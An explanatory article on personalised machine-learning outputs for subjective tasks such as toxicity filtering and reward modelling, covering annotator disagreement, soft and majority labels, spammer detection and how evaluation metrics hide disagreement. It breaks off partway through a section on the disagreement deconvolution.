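# Personalised machine-learning outputs on subjective tasks and the fairness metrics that apply to them

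## Subjective tasks, majority labels and personalised outputs

Developers often build machine-learning systems for questions on which people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a remark is sexist, or which of two answers is better. They usually collect several people's judgements on each item, treat the most common judgement as the correct label, and train and test the system against that label. Everyone who uses the system gets the same output for a given item. A personalised system instead fits its output to the person who receives it, so a prediction can be right for one person and wrong for another. This changes what accuracy means. It also changes what fairness means, because many fairness metrics compare outputs with a correct answer.

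*Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning* (Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon, 2019) lists a few comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages with the votes that people cast on them. Half the voters called this comment toxic and half did not: "The article is true, the Israeli policies are killing Arab children." If readers judge as the voters did, a toxicity filter (a program that hides toxic comments) that hides it from everyone removes a remark that half of them find acceptable, while showing it to everyone exposes the other half to something they find toxic. The filter could also hide it only from the people who would call it toxic, but it would need some way to identify them.

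Voters disagreed on 61% of the comments, even with only two labels to choose from, and Balayn and colleagues report still more disagreement on a five-point scale. In their table, however, everyone called a crude insult toxic, and nobody applied that label to a question about merging some articles on one family.

### Subjective and objective tasks

A subjective task is one on which competent people can give different answers without any of them being wrong. An objective task has one correct answer. Balayn and colleagues classify handwritten digit recognition and spam filtering as objective, and judging the violence of a video clip, the beauty of an image or the toxicity of a sentence as subjective.

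Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document is at the objective end. Identifying sexist or political language is at the subjective end, because people have to draw on their own background and beliefs to do it. Image classification falls in between, because guidelines can define the categories well but some pictures remain ambiguous.

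Kraus and Kroll retell a story that suggests a task can be subjective even when its instructions are well written. Researchers at UCLA set out to sort television programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The researchers had replaced the question people care about with one that has a uniform answer, and few viewers would accept the result.

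A subjective task can include items that everyone agrees on, such as the crude insult. Some disagreements on such a task also arise because people get tired or misread questions, rather than because their opinions differ.

Annotators label data for training or testing, and users receive the system's output. Researchers seldom have judgements from users, so they use annotators' judgements instead. Balayn and colleagues say openly that they do this, and they leave aside whether the two populations differ. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower annotated the Wikipedia data, and they may not judge comments as Wikipedia's editors would. Any result about "users" based on such data depends on the assumption that annotators and users judge alike.

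### From ten votes to one label

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the project that produced the votes. For each of 115,737 comments, the project collected at least ten judgements on whether it contained a personal attack. A companion dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, holds toxicity judgements on more than 100,000 comments.

A majority label is the single label an item keeps after its annotators vote. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the majority label is "attack". Wulczyn and colleagues write this as [0, 1], where the first number stands for "not an attack" and the second for "attack". The label would also be [0, 1] if six or all ten annotators had called the comment an attack. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments with three annotators per comment, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out that a two-to-one vote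 and a unanimous one produce the same label. A model scored against the majority label is counted as wrong when it agrees with the outvoted annotator.

The vote on the comment about Israeli policies is tied, so somebody has to choose a rule for ties. One widely used version of the toxicity data, from a competition on the website Kaggle, records only whether the majority of annotators chose "toxic", according to the documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Read literally, that rule labels a comment with five "toxic" votes out of ten as "not toxic", and a model trained on this version gets no information that anyone objected.

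A soft label keeps the share of votes for each answer. Seven votes out of ten become [0.3, 0.7], and the tied comment becomes [0.5, 0.5]. If a model is trained on soft labels, a score of 0.7 means that it predicts 70% of annotators would call the comment an attack, whereas after training on majority labels the same score means a 70% probability that most of them would.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels. For their best classifier, soft labels raised the rank correlation between its scores and the actual shares of votes from 58.77 to 68.17, on a scale where 100 is perfect. This is unsurprising, since majority labels leave out the shares. But soft labels also improved predictions of the majority label. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, rose from 95.90% to 96.59%.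 The gain is small, but it appeared in all four pairs of models they compared. So there is a case for soft labels even when a developer only wants to serve the majority.

A soft label records the share of votes each label received, but not who cast them. If the same ten people vote on every comment, five "toxic" votes can fall among them in 252 different ways, all of which give [0.5, 0.5]. On a second comment with the same soft label, the five who object may be the same five or the other five. Even a filter that predicted both soft labels perfectly could not use them to determine which readers to hide either comment from.

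*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement whose two tasks reflect this difference. In one, entrants predicted the soft label of each item, and in the other, they predicted the label that a particular annotator had given. Two teams predicted the individual labels first and computed the soft labels from them. This is easy, but individual labels can't be worked out from soft labels without further information about the annotators.

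Averages lose even more information. For one item in the competition, four annotators rated how close in meaning two questions about aliens were, using whole numbers from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a mild "yes" that matches none of their views. The soft label puts a quarter of the weight on each rating, so it at least shows that the annotators split into two camps.

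### One answer per item, per group or per user

A personalised output is an output that depends on the user as well as on the item judged. Three kinds of predictor differ in how much they take into account about the user. Write *x* for the item, *g* for a group to which the user belongs, such as an age group, and *u* for the individual user:

- *f(x)* gives one answer per item, and everyone receives it.
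- *f(x,g)* gives one answer per item and group, so two users in the same group always receive the same answer.
- *f(x,u)* gives one answer per item and user.

Each form contains the one before it. An *f(x,u)* that depends on the user only through their group is an *f(x,g)*, and an *f(x,g)* that does not depend on the group is an *f(x)*. A model that outputs soft labels is still an *f(x)* because it gives every user the same output, though that output gives more information about the item than a single label.

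Suppose ten users, five younger and five older, read the tied comment, and four of the younger users and one of the older ones find it toxic. Either output of *f(x)* matches five of the ten users. In general, if a share *p* of users find a comment toxic, a single output can match at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. An *f(x,g)* that outputs "toxic" for the younger group and "not toxic" for the older one matches eight of the ten users, and only *f(x,u)* can match all ten.

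These are upper limits, and the limit for *f(x,u)* is the hardest to reach because the model has to learn each person's judgement, often from a handful of earlier labels. Balayn and colleagues, who argue for this form, concede that there are usually too few labels to train an accurate model for each user. They suggest a shared model in which some parameters depend on the user, or one that takes personal characteristics as inputs.

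Using groups takes fewer resources, but *f(x,g)* gets two users wrong. One is the younger user who doesn't object to the comment but can't see it because of other young people's opinions. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against inferring a person's judgement from their group, because demographic attributes are linked to judgements in some tasks, such as hate speech detection, but explain little in others. They sort methods by what they predict (a consensus, a group's answer, an annotator's answer or the whole distribution of answers), and these categories correspond closely to *f(x)*, *f(x,g)*, *f(x,u)* and the soft label.

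Some research on personalisation by group developed around tasks with objective answers. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compares a generic model, which uses only the item, with a personalised model, which also uses attributes such as sex and age group. One of its tasks is screening for sleep apnoea, where a patient either has the condition or does not, and group membership helps predict which. On a subjective task, the user's identity determines which answer is correct. The notation is the same for both kinds of task, but a fairness result from medicine does not necessarily apply to toxicity.

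Fairness comes in two broad forms. Group fairness means that some statistic, such as the error rate, is equal between groups of people. Individual fairness means that similar people are treated similarly. A filter can make equally many errors for younger and older users on average and still serve one younger user very badly. Balayn and colleagues compare groups of users by how well a model predicts their opinions, and for this reason they add that unfairness may remain inside the groups.

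### Toxicity filters, reward models and chat assistants

Most of the evidence comes from three settings. The oldest is the toxicity filter. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

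Perspective is a plain *f(x)* that gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it and whoever reads it. Yet Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion", which depends on how readers react. Hartmann and colleagues object that the same comment can drive some readers away and draw others in, so a single score treats a reaction that varies between readers as a fixed property of the text.

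Personalised filters already exist, at least as research systems. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) describes a filter that lets users block or unblock whole categories of content by changing a language model's instructions, without retraining the model. Cost can be an obstacle. In a field study of filters that people wrote for themselves, *Promptimizer* (2025) reported that the language-model calls cost $20–30 per participant per week.

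A reward model scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. To train one, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several drafts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and is often not correct in any absolute sense.

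The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability. If the answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 70% chance. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a brief answer and 30% a detailed one. A shared reward model that exactly fits these votes gives the brief answer a lead of 0.85, so the difference in scores holds the same information as the soft label [0.7, 0.3]. But a system that always picks the higher-scoring answer gives everyone the brief one, including the 30% who prefer detail, as a majority label would.

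Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *PerSPL* that most reward models pool all comparisons in this way and so learn a single notion of a good answer. A personalised reward model makes the score depend on the user as well. They write this as *r(x,y,u)*, where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *u* the user, and the pooled version as *r(x,y)*. These correspond to *f(x,u)* and *f(x)* if the prompt and its candidate answers are together treated as the item.

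Users encounter personalised outputs in chat assistants, which produce text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Researchers therefore have to ask people how good a personalised answer is, and people disagree about that too. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers produced scores whose rank correlation with those ratings was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Weak models may explain some of the shortfall, but the ratings may explain some too, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper argues that the person who receives a personalised answer should ideally judge it.

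## Telling an opinion apart from an error or an unclear question

Disagreement between annotators is a reason to personalise only if it comes from stable opinions. If someone labels a harmless comment toxic because they clicked without reading it, a filter that learns from that label will hide comments from them for no good reason.

Annotators' labels differ for four main reasons. Spammers answer without trying so that they get paid faster. Honest annotators make occasional mistakes. Some questions lack context or come with vague instructions, and annotators fill the gaps in different ways. Annotators can also understand a question the same way but judge the item differently. Xu and Jurgens report that Sandri and colleagues used a similar division in 2023 and found that differing judgement was the main source of disagreement in offensive-language detection.

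It would be convenient if opinions were the stable part of a person's labels and everything else were random, but some errors are stable too. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ ~ *f*(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ).

Here μⱼ is the interpretation that people share, δᵢⱼ is the annotator's lasting departure from it, βⱼ is the ambiguity of the item, ρᵢ is the annotator's general tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ is passing influences such as tiredness. A personalised output should match the annotator's opinion, which is μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. In one illustration, two annotators both consider sarcastic remarks offensive, but one of them keeps missing the sarcasm. That habit belongs to ρᵢ, but because it is regular, a personalised model would learn it and reproduce an error that the person might want corrected.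 Similarly, a model could easily predict the answers of a spammer who always says "no", even though those answers express no opinion.

### Six disputed comments

In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) suggest why annotators disagreed on six comments from the Wikipedia toxicity data. Ten annotators rated each comment from −2 (very toxic) to 2 (very healthy). In the table, −2 and −1 count as toxic, 0 as neutral, and 1 as healthy (nobody chose 2).

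| Comment | Toxic | Neutral | Healthy | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everywhere, you were also very disruptive as well." | 3 | 5 | 2 | No context: a true statement or a criticism |
| "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking." | 5 | 3 | 2 | No information about the people talking |
| Thanks for protecting templates from "gutless vandals" | 4 | 2 | 4 | No instruction for two opposite sentiments in one comment |
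| A complaint that the transition between two paragraphs is "horrible" | 3 | 1 | 6 | No instruction for constructive criticism in negative words |
| A report that someone "told me to stick my head in a bucket of lava" | 6 | 3 | 1 | Differing judgement |
| "What the hell is wrong with this thing?", about edits that do not show | 6 | 3 | 1 | No instruction for comments without a target, or differing judgement |

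Balayn and Bozzon attribute four of the disagreements to missing context or instructions and only one to opinion alone. They chose the comments as illustrations, so these are not proportions for the whole dataset. The two comments at the bottom of the table have the same vote split but different diagnoses, so nobody could work out the cause from the votes alone. The diagnosis of the lava comment is debatable because the writer is reporting what somebody else said, so some annotators may have rated the writer and others the person quoted.

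Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked annotators to explain their labels in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Annotators often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the content, in effect answering different questions. In about 13% of the data, they gave the same label but understood the text differently, so agreement can also be misleading.

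Improving a question and asking it again can show whether the question caused the disagreement. Balayn and Bozzon complain that the Wikipedia annotators got no examples and no guidelines for ambiguous cases. They recommend following psychologists, who specify a remark's author, recipient and setting, ask several questions about it, and average the answers. If annotators agreed once they could see the conversation around "Shush sweetie", their earlier disagreement would be no reason to personalise a filter, because its users would usually see the conversation too.

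Adding instructions is riskier than adding context. A rule that criticism of a text is never toxic would make annotators agree about the "horrible" transition, but an annotator who still dislikes the tone would be applying the rule instead of giving their own judgement. The UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence got their coders to agree in much the same way.

### Removing spammers without removing dissenters

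Developers can also try to identify bad annotators from their labels. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of quality scores for doing this in tasks where some disagreement is legitimate. Every item gets a score for how much its annotators agree, and every annotator gets one for how much they agree with the others. Disagreement lowers an annotator's score less if the item is ambiguous, and annotators with low scores have less effect on an item's score. Because the scores depend on one another, they all start at 1 and the program recalculates them until they stabilise.

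When annotators pick a single label, the similarity between two of them is 1 if they picked the same one and 0 if they did not. An item's unit quality score is then the share of pairs of annotators who agree, with more weight for better annotators. An annotator's worker quality score is a product,

WQS = WWA × WUA,

where WWA is the annotator's average agreement with each other annotator, and WUA is the similarity between the annotator's label and everyone else's combined votes. Items with high agreement count for more in both.

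*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 annotators, 19 of whom choose label A and one label B. In CrowdTruth's first round of calculation, 171 of the 190 pairs agree, so the item scores 0.9. The annotator who chose B agrees with nobody and gets 0 on an item with almost full weight. If ten annotators split evenly instead, the item scores only 0.44, and each annotator still agrees with four of the other nine. CrowdTruth therefore penalises a lone dissenter more than annotators who disagree on a divisive item, and it gives a sincere lone dissenter the same score as one who wasn't paying attention.

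Balayn and Bozzon tested CrowdTruth on the Wikipedia data by comparing its worker quality scores with their own judgements. They read the labels of 60 annotators with very high or very low scores and calculated the share of each annotator's labels that they judged correct. When ratings of −2 and −1 were grouped as toxic and the rest as non-toxic, the two were close, with a mean squared error of 0.0103, or a typical gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original five labels, the error was 0.3133, or a typical gap of 0.56. They also marked 100 comments as ambiguous or clear and compared this with the unit quality scores. The AUC was 0.95 for the same two-way grouping, but 0.48, about as good as guessing, when neutral ratings counted as toxic.

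In the grouping that worked best, the annotators with low scores had given random labels, so a cut-off chosen by hand removed the spammers. But Balayn and Bozzon could not use the scores to tell people who made occasional mistakes from people with a valid minority judgement. They considered CrowdTruth satisfactory for the time being, because only 2.33% of annotators were uncertain cases and removing them left the overall pattern of disagreement unchanged. Their test was easier than the real problem because it used annotators from the two ends of the scale, while many honest dissenters probably fall in between. It also relied on the researchers' own view of which labels were correct, even though more than one label can be correct in this task.

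Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, had a better benchmark because they used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated conversations for harmful language were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 people who answered a survey about crowd work were. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with CrowdTruth, with a simple measure of agreement, and with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator gives the true label instead of spamming. They then removed the lowest-scoring annotators.

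On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, MACE and the simple measure beat that baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline and reduced the variety of labels the most.

These methods work best against spammers who answer at random, but most real spammers don't. The majority labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. If most answers in a dataset are "no", someone who always clicks "no" will agree with the majority more often than an honest dissenter does. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) had also found that most spammers in the Wikipedia data stuck to one positive label, which made agreement look higher than it was.

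Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. At least 15% were spammers in both datasets, so this leaves most of the spam in place. Keeping spammers probably does less harm to a personalised system than removing dissenters, who are the people personalisation is supposed to help. A spammer's labels mainly spoil the predictions for that spammer.

### Disagreeing with the majority and with oneself

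After removing spammers from the Wikipedia data, Balayn and Bozzon calculated how often each annotator's labels differed from the majority label. Only 10.5% of annotators always agreed with the majority. About 51% disagreed around 15% of the time, and 4.5% disagreed at least 20% of the time. Balayn and Bozzon conclude that the majority labels represent a set of opinions that few individuals fully share.

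The 10.5% figure is uncertain. The 2018 workshop paper, which used a larger version of the same data and removed 50 spammers, reports 0.09%, or about four of its 4,301 annotators. Different filtering may explain some of the gap. The 0.09% may also be a proportion of 0.09 misprinted as a percentage, since 9% would be close to the later figure. Neither paper discusses the difference.

Either figure is weak evidence about opinions, because even annotators who share the majority's opinions are likely to disagree with it at least once by mistake. With some 3,500 annotators and ten labels on each of 100,000 comments, the average annotator gave almost 300 labels. Someone who agreed with the majority on every comment but had a 1% chance of mislabelling each one would have only about a 6% chance of never disagreeing. However, a 1% error rate can't account for a 15% disagreement rate, so the 51% figure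 matters more. Finding out how much of that disagreement is opinion would require asking the same people again.

Researchers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did. They then ran their own experiment, in which 16 people labelled 50 items from each of four tasks and labelled them all again two weeks later.

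| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora (whether a word refers to something) | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People contradicted their own earlier answers on about a quarter of the items. On offensive language, they agreed with themselves only six percentage points more often than with another person. The sample is small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher. But these are the items for which personalisation matters most. An earlier study by Abercrombie and others found nearly the same rate of self-agreement for hate speech, 74.5%.

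Inconsistency limits how accurate a personalised model can be. Suppose a person leans towards one of two answers on an item and gives it with probability *q* each time, independently of their earlier answers. They repeat themselves with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If this equals 74.4% on every item, *q* is about 85%, so a model that knew which way the person leaned would still mispredict about 15% of their labels. If the person is instead completely consistent on some items and equally likely to give either answer on the others, the model's accuracy is at most 74.4%. Any mixture of the two patterns gives a limit between 74.4% and about 85%.

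The same calculation for a single shared answer, using the 68.3% agreement between annotators, gives at most about 80%. If all the items were alike, even perfect personalisation would therefore gain only about five points. This is a rough estimate for one small set of difficult items, but it suggests that a modest gain on a subjective task may be close to the largest possible.

How much the limit matters to users depends on why people contradict themselves. If they have a settled opinion and sometimes misclick, a model that follows that opinion serves them better than its measured accuracy suggests. If they're undecided, the model has little to follow.

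Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use repeated labels to separate opinions from unclear questions. They proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with one another and also change their own answers. By this rule, 18% of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30% ambiguous. The idea is sensible, but a test did not support it. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels had no significant relationship with how often people agreed with one another or with themselves. The two researchers also hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for anaphora.

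Asking people for their reasons may work better than asking only for a second label. Chew and colleagues analysed a natural language inference dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues estimated with a fitted model that a typical annotator rejected their own earlier label about 7% of the time. This is far below the quarter found in Abercrombie's experiment, perhaps because people can accept an answer as reasonable even if they wouldn't always choose it again.

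Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that the annotators had differing but coherent interpretations, and that a single true label fits the task poorly. They add that two people may agree because they share a faulty shortcut or expertise that the others lack. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

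### Predicting opinions from demographics

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is the ecological fallacy. A company risks this error if it relies on facts it may already have, such as users' age and gender, because collecting repeated labels and explanations from every user would be tedious. For example, even if white annotators are more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, many individual white annotators may not do so.

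In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators to test whether demographics improve predictions of individual toxicity labels. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by all members of a group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups at random.

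The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, the macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight) was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But the baseline had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment shows only that demographics added nothing to those labels. Demographics might still be useful when a person's own labels are not available.

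*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also examined that case, training a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Besides the text, the model received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics helped a little and the number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no real difference. For annotators the model had never seen, both kinds of information gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone.

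Demographics help with familiar people but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from annotators with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it.

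Other researchers have had more success with demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and annotators' identification numbers made them worse. They also note that the effects of demographics seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic remarks. Age or gender may be the wrong attributes to ask about. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

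*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) makes the best case for using groups, although its purpose is to clean data, not to predict individuals' labels. MACE assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats a minority that consistently disagrees as incompetent. NUTMEG extends MACE by assuming one true label per item and group. An annotator either gives their group's true label or spams, drawing a label from a personal distribution such as "nearly always no". NUTMEG jointly estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's rate of spamming. If the younger annotators of a comment all say "toxic" and the older ones all say "not toxic", it can keep both answers. A younger annotator who often disagrees with the other younger ones gets a low competence score.

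Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels even when the groups often disagreed, whereas majority voting and MACE missed more of them as disagreement grew. Its estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, even fifteen were too few to reach that.

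On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's distribution of politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. The classifiers did not differ significantly on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness data and found disagreements that did not correspond to the groups, for example over encouraging remarks that contained vulgar words.

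Both teams used politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, and their results are compatible. Ivey and colleagues predicted the distribution of a group's ratings, while Orlikowski and colleagues predicted each person's rating. Groups can differ enough from each other to make the group prediction work even when their members disagree too much for group membership to predict one person's rating. The simulations avoid this difficulty because they give every member of a group the same opinion. NUTMEG can supply better training labels for an *f(x,g)* predictor, described in the previous section, but it would treat a younger user who disagrees with other younger users as a source of noise. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group people by their labelling behaviour, but have not tested this.

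### From annotators to users

Even when annotators' opinions are recorded accurately, they may not represent the opinions of users. In the Wikipedia data, Balayn and Bozzon counted 1,862 annotators between 18 and 30 and only 30 over 60, and they warn that results for the rarest groups are not statistically sound. The annotators in both of Orlikowski's studies lived in the United States. Annotators also read comments under different conditions from users. They are paid per task, which rewards speed, and they often see a comment without the discussion it came from. A user reads it in a conversation they care about, and may be the person it insults. Some of the disagreement in the data would probably disappear if annotators read comments as users do, and new disagreement might appear.

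Balayn and Bozzon recommend deciding which user characteristics matter before recruiting annotators who share them. They expect this to be expensive, and the match may not last, because both the users and the comments can change. A matched sample would also not solve the problem of new users, who have not labelled anything yet. If demographics help as little in predicting unfamiliar people's judgements as Orlikowski and colleagues found, a system has to ask new users for some judgements or start by giving them the same answer as everyone else.

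## How evaluation hides disagreement among users

A developer who tests a toxicity filter usually reports a single number, such as accuracy. To calculate it, they choose test comments, settle on a correct label for each, and average the filter's errors over all the comments. Any of these steps can hide that the filter serves some people much worse than others.

### Dropping items and merging votes

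Some researchers leave out items on which annotators disagree. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), on an earlier round of the Learning With Disagreements competition, mentions a 2009 method for excluding such "hard" items. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, concede that this can improve test accuracy on hate speech and sentiment. They object that a deployed system will still encounter contested items and its users will still hold the opinions that the researchers removed.

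Evaluating a model only on items where annotators agree can raise its score considerably. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people and a language model labelled each turn of a set of conversations. When the model had to choose between two labels, its agreement with the most common human label was 0.93 on turns where all five people agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.755 where only two did. Only about a quarter of the turns were unanimous, so a developer who kept just those would report 0.93 without knowing how the model did on the rest. The paper treats human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, but on a subjective task, a low score on contested items may also mean that the model sided with a reasonable minority.

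Merging votes into majority labels also raises scores. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people coded each text, and language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with the individual coders, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons. The majority label is the better target if the coders differed because of random slips, but if they differed in opinion, the score rises because it leaves out the coders whose answers the model didn't match.

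Suppose that there are two possible labels, that a share *m* of annotators chose the majority label on every item, and that a model predicts this label with accuracy *A*. When the model matches the majority it is right for a share *m* of the annotators, and otherwise it is right for 1 − *m*. Its accuracy on individual labels is therefore

*Am* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *m*),

which is lower than *A* by (1 − *m*)(2*A* − 1). If *m* is 88%, a model with 76% accuracy on majority labels loses about six points, and a perfect one loses twelve. So the better a model gets at predicting the majority, the more its score overstates how often it agrees with people.

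Balayn and colleagues measured this gap in their 2018 workshop paper. They trained a simple classifier in three ways on the Wikipedia toxicity data, which they call the Jigsaw dataset, and tested it on a sample balanced between clear and contested comments.

| Training data | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Individual labels | 0.77 | 0.71 |
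| Individual labels and annotators' demographics | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The choice of test labels changed the result by six or seven points, while the choice of training data changed it by at most one point. Judging by this table, giving the model each annotator's age, gender and education also had no benefit.

### Four models with the same accuracy

Average accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from some users to others. Suppose 10 of 100 users are dissenters. One filter is right 80% of the time for the other 90 users and 40% of the time for the dissenters. Another is right 76% of the time for everyone. If all users judge the same number of comments, both filters have an average accuracy of 76%.

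Balayn's (2018) master's thesis, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, tested whether the usual scores could detect differences in how models treat dissenters. Balayn built four models that were expected to differ in this way. Two received only the comment, so they had to predict the same answer for every annotator. The other two also received the annotator's demographics, either as numbers on a scale or as separate yes-or-no inputs (one-hot encoding), so Balayn expected them to predict minority opinions better.

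| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on "toxic" labels | Accuracy on "non-toxic" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.6885 | 0.6164 | 0.7607 |
| Trained on individual labels | 0.6897 | 0.6194 | 0.7600 |
| With demographics, on a scale | 0.6899 | 0.6410 | about 0.739 |
| With demographics, one-hot | 0.6892 | 0.6387 | 0.7398 |

(The thesis prints 0.6899 where the table has 0.739. This is probably a copying error, since overall accuracy in the other rows is the mean of the two figures beside it.)

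The overall accuracies differed by at most 0.14 percentage points. Compared with the model trained on majority labels, the models with demographics were about two points better on "toxic" labels and two points worse on "non-toxic" ones, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

Balayn considers two explanations for the similar averages. Either the test data held too few contested sentences for the models to differ, or gains on some labels offset losses on others. Balayn rejects the first because annotators clearly disagree in this dataset. That reason is not quite enough, since real disagreement can still affect few labels, but the sample was balanced to include contested sentences, and the table shows gains offsetting losses.

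Accuracy on each label does not show whether dissenters benefited, because a model that calls more comments toxic will get more "toxic" labels right and more "non-toxic" ones wrong, whoever gave them. Researchers have to break the results down by annotator to find out who benefited. When Balayn and colleagues did this in the workshop paper, grouping annotators by average disagreement rate, demographics improved accuracy for those who often disagreed with the majority.

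### Re-scoring a classifier against stable opinions

Testing against individual labels treats every labelling mistake as an opinion. Gordon and colleagues designed the disagreement deconvolution to remove these mistakes while keeping the disagreement.

They define an annotator's primary label as the one that the annotator would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let *p* be the probability that a given label is not the primary one. As in the earlier calculation from Abercrombie's repeated labels, where *q* was 1 − *p*, people who choose between two labels contradict themselves at a rate *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives

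*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a later Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, which contains 100,696 repeated labels. Few comments had enough repeats to analyse alone, so they pooled comments with similar levels of agreement. On comments where 55–60% of annotators had chosen the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is 17.6%.

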